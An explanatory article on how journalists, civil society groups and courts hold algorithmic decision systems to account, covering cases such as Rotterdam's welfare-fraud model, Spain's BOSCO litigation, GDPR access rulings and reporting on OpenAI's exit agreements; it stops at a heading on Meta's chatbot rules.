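# How journalists, civil society groups and courts hold algorithmic systems to account

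## What is being checked and who checks it

Governments and companies use software to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, whom fraud inspectors visit, who gets a job interview and which defendants wait for trial in jail. Software that makes or strongly shapes such a decision is called an automated decision system. Algorithmic accountability is the work of finding out how these systems operate, whom they harm and who should answer for the harm. Regulators do some of this work, but checking governments' systems often falls to investigative journalists and civil society groups, according to Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), a handbook for people who investigate such systems. University researchers and lawyers do much of the rest.

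Definitions of these systems differ in how much the software has to do. The toolkit reserves the term "automated decision-making system" for software that decides with no human involved. Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024), a briefing on welfare technology, uses "semi-automated" for systems in which a person takes part, often by reviewing cases that the software selects. A wider definition that includes semi-automated systems suits the problem better because, as the journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos explained in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), a report published by Columbia Journalism Review, even when an official makes the final decision, the software has already steered that official towards certain files or a recommended answer.

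### A fixed rule and a risk score

The simplest automated decision system applies a fixed rule. Suppose a benefits office refuses help to anyone who owns more than one car. A programmer writes the rule into the software, which looks up each applicant in the vehicle register and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Serbia's Social Card registry is close to this. Under a law in force since March 2022, it combines data on social assistance claimants from a range of government databases, and officials use it to determine who is eligible. A social worker told Amnesty International that staff used to know which records were wrong. A person in extreme poverty might have several cars on the register, all long since sold for scrap. Even a public and sensible rule can lead to a mistaken refusal when the records are wrong.

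A risk score, by contrast, is a number that ranks how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as committing fraud or reoffending. Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients this way. Developers assemble training data, meaning past cases, rather than writing the scoring rules by hand. A machine-learning model derives the rules from those cases and applies them to new people. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person gets a visit or a letter.

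People often create training data by labelling thousands of examples, so their judgements pass into the model, as Diakopoulos pointed out in his Columbia Journalism Review report. If fraud inspectors spent ten years visiting homes in one district, most of the fraud on record will be in that district, however much there is elsewhere.

Removing ethnicity from the data does not necessarily prevent discrimination either, because other variables can act as proxies for it. A proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Postcode is the usual example, because where ethnic groups live apart, a person's postcode gives a good deal of information about their ethnicity. Anyone who reads a fixed rule can see whether it uses postcode, but in a model with many variables, several that look harmless may act as a proxy in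 combination.

An investigator checking a fixed rule asks whether the rule is lawful and whether the records it uses are correct. If the system produces a score, the investigator also has to ask how often its predictions are wrong, and for whom.

### Why outsiders see so little

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Companies treat their software as a trade secret, and the US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets in software they bought from outside. Agencies also argue that people who know how a system works will game it. This argument has some merit, and Diakopoulos himself raised it against publishing too much detail, but its strength depends on which variable is disclosed. Claimants who learn that a model counts undeclared income might hide it better, but they can do very little with the knowledge that it counts age or disability.

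Complexity also makes both kinds of system hard to check. Some government programs are 20 or 30 years old, and an investigator who obtains the code may find that it runs only on equipment nobody has any more. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) notes that the inner workings of much of today's machine learning baffle even professionals. An investigator can still learn a lot from an outside test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, without access to its code, model or training data. The idea comes from older studies of discrimination, in which two people alike in everything but, say, ethnicity apply to the same landlord and researchers compare the answers. An outside test shows what a system does but not why. For example, ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, collected thousands of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and reported that in one instance the campaign was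 targeting people by age. The campaign was actually using donation history, which was correlated with age.

The most damaging obstacle is that people do not know a system scored them, so they cannot complain about it, tip off a reporter or look for a lawyer. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and to post a notice with the job listing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that use no such tool have nothing to post, so these figures do not show how many broke the law. But applicants to the other 378 employers could not learn from a notice whether a tool would score them. Some public bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use, which should help, but *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) found the information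 in them too abstract to mean much to outsiders.

Regulators and official audits leave much of this unchecked. An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated standard, and much depends on who hires the auditor. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes any auditor who has a contract with the audited organisation as internal, including the "independent auditors" that large platforms must hire under the European Union's Digital Services Act. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), most AI audits are internal, and the public does not always hear of them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes the danger that an audit can meet its legal standard yet lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, suspects that the Digital Services Act audits have this weakness, though he is proposing his own method to improve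 on them. Enforcement is also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city's knowledge of its own tools depends on what its agencies choose to report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026); the city replied that its latest list was its longest yet.

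### Reporting on algorithms

Diakopoulos first wrote about algorithmic accountability in August 2013, in a *Slate* article on words that search engines refuse to autocomplete. He developed the idea in a 2014 report and a 2015 journal article, *Algorithmic Accountability*, which treats algorithmic accountability reporting as a way to reveal software's power, biases and influence in society. His later handbook chapter, *The Algorithms Beat*, gives a definition that is easier to use, describing it as journalism's old watchdog role, now turned on "the power wielded through algorithms".

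Diakopoulos wanted reporters to cover software as they would a police department or a planning office, as something that makes decisions about people and sometimes makes bad ones. Much technology reporting instead treats it as a product, covering what it does, what it costs and how the company is doing. He sorts the stories that result from his approach into four kinds: a system may discriminate, make errors in its predictions or classifications, or break a law or social norm, or people may misuse it. An autocomplete suggestion that links a person's name to a crime is an example of the third kind. In an example of the fourth, officials in Broward County, Florida, scored women with a tool for predicting reoffending that its maker had calibrated for men.

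The method was also new to most newsrooms because it came from experimental science. For the *Slate* story, Diakopoulos used a script to enter 110 sex-related words into Google and Bing and recorded which ones brought up no suggestions. He then put "child" in front of each and found that some of the suggestions led to child sexual abuse material, which both the law and the companies' own policies prohibited. He got the story by comparing the search engines' outputs with those policies, without a leak from an insider.

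In his 2014 report, Diakopoulos wrote mostly about reverse engineering, which means working out how a system operates from its inputs and outputs, and he insisted that reporters must still find out why. In the later chapter he recommends starting with outcomes and worrying less about the exact mechanism. This is more practical for a newsroom with little access, and it fits what happened with the Obama emails. But if a reporter can show unequal results and cannot explain them, the company or agency can blame something else. In one of his own studies, Diakopoulos found longer waits for Uber cars in Washington neighbourhoods with more people of colour, even after allowing for income and population density, but he could not say how much of the gap came from the pricing software and how much from the drivers.

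### Suing for more than one person

Public-interest litigation means bringing a lawsuit to change law or practice for many people besides the claimant. It is often called strategic litigation, a term McCorkindale and McHarg (2021) prefer because it is broader. The term has no settled definition. For *Conceptualising strategic litigation*, van der Pas (2021) searched three databases for it and found that almost a third of the results did not clearly define it, and that some campaign groups that say they practise it do not define it either.

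The legal scholars Michael Ramsden and Kris Gledhill made the best-known attempt in 2019, by going through the first 100 results of a Google search for the phrase. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, a study of Australian litigation over automated decisions, report the four features they arrived at:

1. It seeks outcomes with a long-term impact, beyond the complaint that started the case.
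2. It can serve a range of purposes.
3. It has several objectives at once, and they reach beyond effects inside the court system.
4. It takes "litigation" broadly, so that tribunals and international complaint bodies count.

Given where they came from, these features describe how people use the phrase, and they will not classify every lawsuit cleanly. The third and fourth matter most in practice. Because the objectives reach beyond the courtroom, a lost case can still help achieve them. One of the twenty people whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed, the solicitor Lizzie O'Shea, described suing Melbourne's city council for failing to stop the harassment of patients outside an abortion clinic. The clinic lost, but politicians had been saying that the council was responsible, and once the judgment showed that it had no duty to act, they had to consider a new law. Including tribunals matters because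 a court that reviews a government decision usually considers only whether it was lawful. Another forum has to decide whether it was right on the facts, which may be all that matters to somebody whom a computer has wrongly refused a benefit.

A claimant first needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. A group that has spent two years documenting a scoring system may have no standing to challenge it if the law requires a claimant whom the system harmed. The group must then find such a person, but most people with a score don't know they have one. Those who do know may not object. Lauren Perry, a technology policy specialist, told Fraser and Stardust about "technology deference", the assumption that if the computer decided it, it must be right. The other barrier is money. In Australia, a losing claimant may have to pay the other side's costs as well as their own, which is a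 large financial risk for someone disputing a welfare payment.

### Who can do what

Kun argues that accountability requires a forum, meaning whoever does the checking, that can request information from the responsible party, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. Without the power to sanction, in his view, there is no accountability. Most outsiders lack at least one of these powers when they work alone, which plausibly explains why they so often work together.

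Reporters can tell the public about a system it had never heard of, and they need neither a client nor a court's permission to do so. But they cannot order anybody to answer, and their only sanction is public pressure. Diakopoulos claims only that journalism gives a first diagnosis and sounds an alarm, and that others investigate further.

Civil society groups organise challenges to algorithmic systems and sustain them. They often know the people affected before any journalist does. In Serbia, a local group called the A11 Initiative joined others in asking Amnesty International to look into the Social Card law. Civil society groups can also keep working on a case for years after news coverage ends. Amnesty and fourteen partners, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged a risk-scoring system used in French family benefits before the country's highest administrative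 court. The groups' weakness is that they campaign for a particular outcome, and an agency will point this out when confronted with their statistics.

Academics can validate an audit's findings. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors with no tie to the organization they audit risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. In 2016, ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and the score's maker disputed how ProPublica had measured bias. A newsroom cannot settle such a dispute on its own authority, but scholars can check the data and explain which measure suits which question. Scholarship by itself changes little, however. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, after setting aside many that discussed fairness in the abstract without examining a real system. They also looked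 at audits from journalism, law firms and other fields, and concluded that only a subset of audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

Courts can order an agency to hand over documents, stop using a system or pay people back. Fraser and Stardust credit a class action with ending Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, after tribunal rulings, press reports and two official inquiries had failed to stop it. It is hard to say how much those earlier efforts helped the lawsuit. Courts can act only once someone brings a case, and by then the harm has usually happened.

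A complete project has seven steps. Investigators find a system, obtain its documents or data, test it and publish the results. Lawyers then sue, prove the case and enforce the judgment. Many projects stop at publication, and the order can change. Amnesty International, for example, had to sue to obtain documents. In September 2020 it asked the New York police for records of how they had used facial recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters. The police refused, and refused again on appeal. Amnesty and a local privacy group sued in July 2021, and the court ordered disclosure in August 2022. By the end of 2025 the two groups had received nearly 2,700 documents.

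## Finding an algorithmic system and obtaining its documents, code and data

Anyone requesting a system's records must first know that the system exists and which office runs it. The first hint usually comes from a purchase contract, a company's advertising, a court decision, a public register or a person the system refused. Each source reveals some kinds of system and misses others.

### Where leads come from

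Complaints are most useful when people know they were refused something they applied for. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom that also brings lawsuits, ran an online calculator to help people check whether they qualified for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The results did not always match those of BOSCO, the government software that determines who gets the discount. This was a good lead because the eligibility rules are public, so refusing someone who meets them means there is an error in the data or the software.

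Risk scores produce far fewer complaints of this kind, because most people don't know they have one. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how reporters obtained Rotterdam's scoring model and worked with a local newspaper, Vers Beton, to trace people it had flagged. One of them was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly, though she had done nothing wrong.

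Public bodies generally have to advertise large purchases, so procurement notices can reveal software that nobody has complained about. The notice gives the buyer, the supplier, the price and a description of the work. Officials rarely use the word "algorithm", so searches for "fraud detection", "risk assessment", "case prioritisation" or "eligibility check" tend to find more. For an investigation of artificial intelligence in Spanish healthcare, Civio cross-referenced cases and contracts from several regions and found large investments and doubtful outsourcing of diagnoses, according to its *Management Report 2025*. Procurement notices don't cover software that an agency writes itself. The official gazette is a better place to look for those systems. For example, a Spanish ministerial order of October 2017 set out how electricity companies had to use BOSCO.

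Suppliers also name their customers when they advertise. FAST Enterprises was one of the main companies behind MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Feathers reported in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the company's promotional material listed six other states that used its unemployment benefits software, but he could not tell whether all six used it to detect fraud. Investigators can use a customer list to decide where to send requests, but it doesn't show how each customer uses the product.

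Court judgments can show how a system is used when the agency won't disclose it. Civio analysed 250 court decisions to explain a table of risk variables that Spanish prisons use when deciding on temporary release. Nobody had updated the table since 1993. Civio also asked the police how they were using Veripol, a much-publicised program for detecting false crime reports, and learned that they had stopped using it in October 2024. Investigators should therefore ask any agency early on whether the system is still running and when it was in use.

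### What the registers hold and omit

A public algorithm register should make much of this searching unnecessary. The Dutch national Algorithm Register opened in December 2022. Public bodies write their own entries, which typically give a system's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and how staff are involved in the decision. The register began as voluntary, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a body has no algorithmic system.

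The United Kingdom publishes records of algorithmic tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to file a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The requirement does not cover local councils or police forces, which make many of the decisions an investigator would want to examine. Departments can also leave out details they would be entitled to withhold if someone requested them.

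The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers must register the system, and public bodies must register their use of it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so benefits systems may not be listed there in 2026. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a program like BOSCO would probably never appear.

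None of the three obliges an authority to publish code, a model file or training data. Digital Government's *Soft launch of open-source code platform for government* (2026) announced a shared site for Dutch government code in April 2026, still as a pilot. Spain has no mandatory national register, and Civio is campaigning for one. For now, a register entry is most useful for finding the system's official name, the responsible department and any assessment it mentions, because an agency is less likely to misunderstand a request that uses its own terms.

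### Drafting the request

A freedom-of-information (FOI) request asks a public body for records that people have a legal right to see. It normally covers documents the body already has, so a request for "all evaluations of the system's error rates since 2020" is more useful than the question "Is your system biased?", which asks for an opinion and which an official can answer with a reassuring sentence.

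The most useful files, roughly in the order to ask for them, are these:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Contract, tender documents and annexes | The supplier, the price, who owns the software and which tests the supplier promised |
| User manual and staff instructions | What officials see on the screen and what they must do with it |
| Data protection and equality impact assessments | Which risks the authority foresaw and what legal basis it relies on |
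| List of variables, with definitions and sources | Whether the system uses protected traits or likely proxies |
| Test results and evaluations | Which errors the authority already knew about |
| Source code | The exact rules of a fixed-rule system, or how developers trained a machine-learning model |
| Model file | The scoring rules that a machine-learning model derived from past cases |
| Training data | Which people the model learned from and how officials had labelled them |

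Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. For a fixed-rule system, it contains every rule, so someone who can read code can compare it with the law line by line. For a machine-learning model, the code may show only how developers cleaned the data and ran the training. An investigator also needs the model file to calculate anyone's score, and the training data to see where the scoring rules came from. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, calls the code, model file and training data the "holy trinity of algorithmic accountability".

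Requesting the contract first is practical because it names other documents. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, obtained contracts for Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product sold to cities and states. The contracts listed specific deliverables, including validation tests. When EPIC asked for the test results, the agencies stalled or called them proprietary. Those responses were still informative, because an agency that calls test results confidential usually has some, and it can no longer say that it doesn't understand the request.

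Working through the list one item at a time can take years, however. A reasonable compromise is to file separate requests at the same time, one for the ordinary paperwork and another for the code, model and data. The agency can then release the manual while it argues about the code. The wording might run like this:

1. The contract with [supplier] for [system], including all annexes and amendments.
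2. The results of every test that the contract requires the supplier to carry out.
3. The list of input variables in the version in use on 1 March 2026, with the definition and source of each.
4. All evaluations of accuracy or unequal treatment since the system began operating, in their original file format.
5. If you withhold any part of these records, the remainder, with the legal ground for each deletion.

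It helps to specify dates and versions in a request, because agencies revise their systems and a manual from one year may not describe the model from another. It also helps to ask for files in their original format, because a printed spreadsheet loses its formulas. Spanish law, like many others, does not require applicants to give a reason, but officials may consider one when weighing disclosure against secrecy, so a sentence on the public interest at stake may help.

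Whether to ask for code depends on the country. EPIC's staff did not ask for Fraudcaster's code or training data, and Feathers says he usually doesn't ask for them either, because American agencies and appeal bodies have treated them as protected in privately built systems. In Europe, Lighthouse Reports asked for everything, including code and training data.

### How Rotterdam's files came out

Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing more than 100 requests in a dozen countries. It went through further correspondence and appeals in almost every country and paid fees in places such as Ireland, where authorities increasingly pass on the cost of answering. Most authorities resisted by arguing either that disclosure would help fraudsters or that the technology belonged to someone else.

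Of the dozens of cities that the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share the code. Since 2017 the city had used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud investigations. It also released the list of 315 variables, evaluations of the model's performance and the handbook that its data scientists used. It did not release the model file until it faced the prospect of a court case, and by then, as Feathers reports, negotiations had lasted a year.

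The city released the training data by accident. Officials sent the reporters histograms, bar charts that show how many cases fall into each range of values, without realising that the charts' source code contained the underlying data. A chart made for a web browser often contains the data behind it. Anyone who receives such files should open them in a plain text editor as well as viewing the chart, and should check spreadsheets for hidden sheets. Anyone who finds personal records there is also responsible for keeping them safe, since they can be as intimate as these, which described people on welfare in detail, including the length of their last romantic relationship.

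The reporters got the training data by luck, and the rest by persisting and being ready to sue. Timing may also have helped. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, and a city has less reason to worry about claimants learning to game a system it no longer uses.

The reporters used the files to show that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender, among other things. This does not mean that Rotterdam was worse than other cities. Lighthouse Reports chose Rotterdam because it opened its files, and cities that refused escaped the same examination. Officials elsewhere may well have concluded that refusing is safer, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

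### BOSCO in the Spanish courts

The question about BOSCO was narrower than the one about Rotterdam's model, because BOSCO applies fixed rules. An electricity company enters the details of an applicant and the household, and BOSCO checks them and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. It gives neither the company nor the applicant a reason when someone fails to qualify. It gives a reason only when it could not complete the check.

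In 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the public body that hears such disputes. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification, the test results and any other deliverable that explained how the application worked. It allowed the ministry to withhold the source code on intellectual property grounds.

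Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* publishes the functional analysis and use cases that the ministry handed over. These documents were useful even without the code, because an investigator could compare them with the regulation. In 2019 Civio reported significant errors in BOSCO. It later told the courts that the application had wrongly refused widows and had demanded a consent from large families that the rules did not require. Civio wanted the code to find out whether there were more errors.

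A court ruled against Civio in December 2021, and the National Court did the same in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay the costs of the appeal. By then the government had added a security argument to its original one about intellectual property. A senior IT official warned that an attacker who studied the code could find an unknown weakness, reach sensitive records such as an applicant's disability or status as a victim of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body, reported that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any application more serious.

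Civio objected that the government should not be allowed to add reasons in court that the Transparency Council had not accepted, but it lost that point at every level. The National Court also remarked that Civio could have offered its own technical evidence against the security claims. Spain's highest court cannot reopen findings of fact. It therefore makes sense for anyone suing over code to expect a security argument and have an expert ready for the first hearing, even if the original refusal did not mention security.

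On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. Its judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), still accepted part of the government's case. Civio had argued that BOSCO translates legal rules into code and so, like a regulation, could not have copyright protection. The judges held that BOSCO is a computer program and that the state owns the copyright. Civio had conceded at the hearing that copyright applied.

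But Spanish law lets an authority withhold information only when doing so is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The judges therefore asked what harm disclosure would do to the state as copyright owner. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and those purposes matter little when a public body writes a program for a public task and does not compete in a market. An authority could also limit any remaining risk with conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on or a duty of confidentiality.

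The Tribunal Supremo accepted as fact that disclosure could increase the security risk, but found that the lower courts had refused it simply because a risk existed, without weighing that risk against anything. If disclosure makes every program more vulnerable, this argument would keep every program secret, and the legislature had not created an exception that wide. The code contained no applicants' personal data. Outside scrutiny might even improve security by exposing weaknesses early, and Spain had already published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID.

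In favour of disclosure, the judges weighed the fact that BOSCO decides on a benefit for vulnerable people, gives no reasons, and can repeat one mistake across thousands of applications. The National Court had reasoned that the program needed no inspection because anyone wrongly refused could challenge the refusal. Such challenges work poorly when applicants don't know why they were refused. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that the ministry's explanation of how BOSCO functioned was not enough, because only the code would show whether it followed the law. It left each side to pay its own costs.

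### Answering a refusal elsewhere

Civio reads the judgment as applying to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens, but the judges wrote only that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. The precedent is stronger the more closely a system resembles BOSCO, a state-owned program that applies published rules to a social right.

A refusal based on trade secrets is the hardest to answer, because a private supplier does compete in a market. But the contract may show that the authority owns the software, in which case the Spanish reasoning fits better. If the supplier owns it, the applicant can ask for records that the authority produced itself, such as instructions to staff, its own evaluations and its correspondence about faults. The applicant should also ask what specific harm would follow from releasing each item, since a list of variables is much less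 useful to a competitor than a model file. Offering to accept confidentiality may get the applicant access to the code, but reporters should think hard before they agree, because they could learn of a fault they cannot publish.

The best reply to a refusal on security grounds is to narrow the request. An applicant can say in advance that the agency may remove passwords, server addresses and access keys, since these do not help check whether a program follows the law. If the agency still refuses, it should have to explain why releasing the rest of this particular program would be dangerous.

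Agencies also argue that disclosure would let people game the system. This argument is weak for a fixed-rule system, since claimants can already read the rules in the legislation. For a risk score, the person requesting the records can ask the agency to explain, for each variable, how a claimant could exploit knowing it. They can also request a retired version, as La Quadrature du Net did with the French family-benefits score, but the agency can then say it has fixed whatever the old version got wrong.

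Privacy is often a sound reason for withholding training data, which consists of records about real people. BOSCO's code contained no such records, so the judgment is of little help to someone requesting training data. Spanish law lifts the restriction if the authority first removes anything that could identify a person. Removing names may not achieve this when the file has hundreds of details about each claimant. Tables of totals are safer to request, for example how many people of each age group and sex the system selected, and in how many of those cases inspectors then found fraud. Those figures can be enough to calculate error rates.

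Many agencies don't answer requests. EPIC found this with several American agencies, although the law requires them to respond. An applicant should note the legal deadline on the day of filing and appeal as soon as it passes, since the time to appeal may be short. Deadlines vary considerably between countries, and Civio has reported that Italy, Germany and Spain allow the slowest replies in Europe.

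### When an authority ignores the ruling

Civio won the right to BOSCO's code, but at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, the government still had not handed it over. Civio included enforcing the ruling in its plan for 2026.

It is unclear whether the government has since complied. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights litigation in Europe, described a €25,000 grant to Civio for work that builds on the judgment. The announcement, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), does not mention a handover. Civio's English *News* page did not mention one at the end of that month either, but its latest entry was from November 2025, so the omission proves little. Civio is using the grant to prepare new requests about other systems, including some in social security and public employment services. It will record which authorities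 refuse and why, and choose two or three cases that might go to court.

The delay fits a wider pattern. Civio found that Spanish authorities had ignored 1,266 transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025, 324 at central government level and 942 at regional and local level. Hundreds of other disputes had gone to court. Without the total number of rulings, these figures cannot show what share authorities ignore, but they do show that applicants who win a ruling may still have to fight to get it enforced. Civio attributes the problem to a lack of consequences for officials who do nothing.

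### What one person can demand

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to obtain information, from companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply and cannot usually charge. If it makes purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Organisations have often avoided explaining this logic by arguing that a human made the final decision or that the logic was a trade secret. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have weakened these arguments.

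The first, SCHUFA (C-634/21), came in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights. It said that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

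The reasoning in SCHUFA clearly matters for public risk scores, but how far it extends is uncertain. That case concerned a refused contract, whereas a fraud score may lead only to an investigation, after which an official decides about the benefit. A claimant would have to show that officials rely heavily on the score when they choose whom to investigate, and that an investigation affects people seriously enough for the reasoning to apply. BOSCO is a simpler case because electricity companies must follow it. In November 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classified it as an automated decision under the GDPR.

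In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court explained what an organisation has to disclose. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her unlikely to pay. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be acceptable to show her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

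The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

A good access request follows this wording closely and asks which of the person's data the system used, where the data came from, what score or category resulted, who received it, and what change in the data would have altered the outcome. The answer is unlikely to include code, because the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision is different from a duty to hand over the program, as the Tribunal Supremo observed in the BOSCO judgment. One person's answer also does not show whether a system treats groups differently. A newsroom or campaign group can ask many people to send the same request and share the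 replies, but volunteers are likely to be people with a grievance. Their replies can reveal which variables a system uses and expose errors in individual cases, but not how common those errors are among everyone it scores.

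## Reporting on AI companies through insiders, leaked documents and court files

FOI laws apply to public bodies, so a reporter cannot use them to ask OpenAI for its safety tests or Meta for the rules its chatbots follow. A government department may release its correspondence with a company, and the GDPR lets people ask for their own data, but neither gives reporters a company's internal memos. Reporters get those from current and former staff, leaked documents and court files. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They have less control over what it learns about their policies, because hundreds of people may have read or signed those, while only a few employees may witness an incident.

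### Checking the material and protecting the source

An insider can explain what happened and tell a reporter which documents exist. Before relying on an insider, the reporter uses evidence such as a contract or work email to confirm that the person worked at the company, and checks that the job gave them access to what they describe. The reporter also asks how they know. Someone who was in a meeting is a better source than someone who heard about it afterward, and two people who heard about it from the same colleague count as one source.

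The reporter and source should agree before the conversation on what the reporter may publish and how the story will describe the source, because phrases such as "on background" mean different things to different people. They should not use the company's computers, phones or accounts to communicate, because the employer can search them. "A former safety researcher" could describe many people at a large company, but it nearly identifies the source if only four people have left the team.

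A leaked document is easier to check than a source's memory. Reporters compare copies from different people, see whether the names, job titles and dates fit what they already know, and ask the company whether the document is genuine. That last step can expose the source. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, gave the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to verify it. According to the FBI's affidavit, creases suggested that someone had printed the report, records showed that six people had done so, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. She went to prison. It is safer to quote the relevant passages to the company than to send it the file. Even the wording can identify a leaker if the company has given each employee a slightly different version, so it helps to have a second copy to compare.

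In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant documents, many of which stay confidential. These become public when a party files them with the court as exhibits, unless the judge seals them, and a news organisation can ask the judge to lift the seal. A reporter can usually authenticate an exhibit easily by downloading it from the court's docket and checking whether the other side disputed it. But lawyers choose exhibits to help their client, so the opponent's filing is worth checking too, as it may contain the rest of an email chain. A company's own email is much stronger evidence than a complaint, which contains only one side's allegations. Reporters usually have no confidential source to protect, but exhibits can name junior staff or customers who have little to do with the dispute, and a story can leave those names out.

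### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the American news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Equity, a share in the company's ownership, often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

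Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the exit papers should never have mentioned doing so, and that he had not known they did. Vox had obtained hundreds of pages of documents. Without them, the story might have ended with former employees' word against Altman's.

One was a termination letter signed by the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. It gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Another was the incorporation papers of the company that handled the equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. They contained several clauses that let the company cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it.

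The emails showed how OpenAI used these powers. Some departing employees had seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future share sales. The company was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff could sell their shares mainly at sales it arranged, and exclusion could leave their equity worth little. Altman's assurance that the company had never taken equity back did not address this threat. Vox asked four employment law specialists whether such terms were normal, and one called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

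Vox published key documents with its second article, so readers could check the wording and the signatures. OpenAI then said it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused. He did not directly answer a question about how the clauses had got into papers Altman signed without Altman knowing they were there.

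Altman's signature on the papers does not prove that he read them, but Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a sworn declaration, which Fortune (2025) found in a court filing connected with Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because the declaration is on the public record under Markov's name, it is better evidence than an anonymous quotation. It is still one person's account of another's state of mind, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

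The reporting also gave regulators and legislators information they could act on. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, asking it to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. They also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office provided a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August and later introduced a federal whistleblower bill.

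### Meta's rules for chatbots

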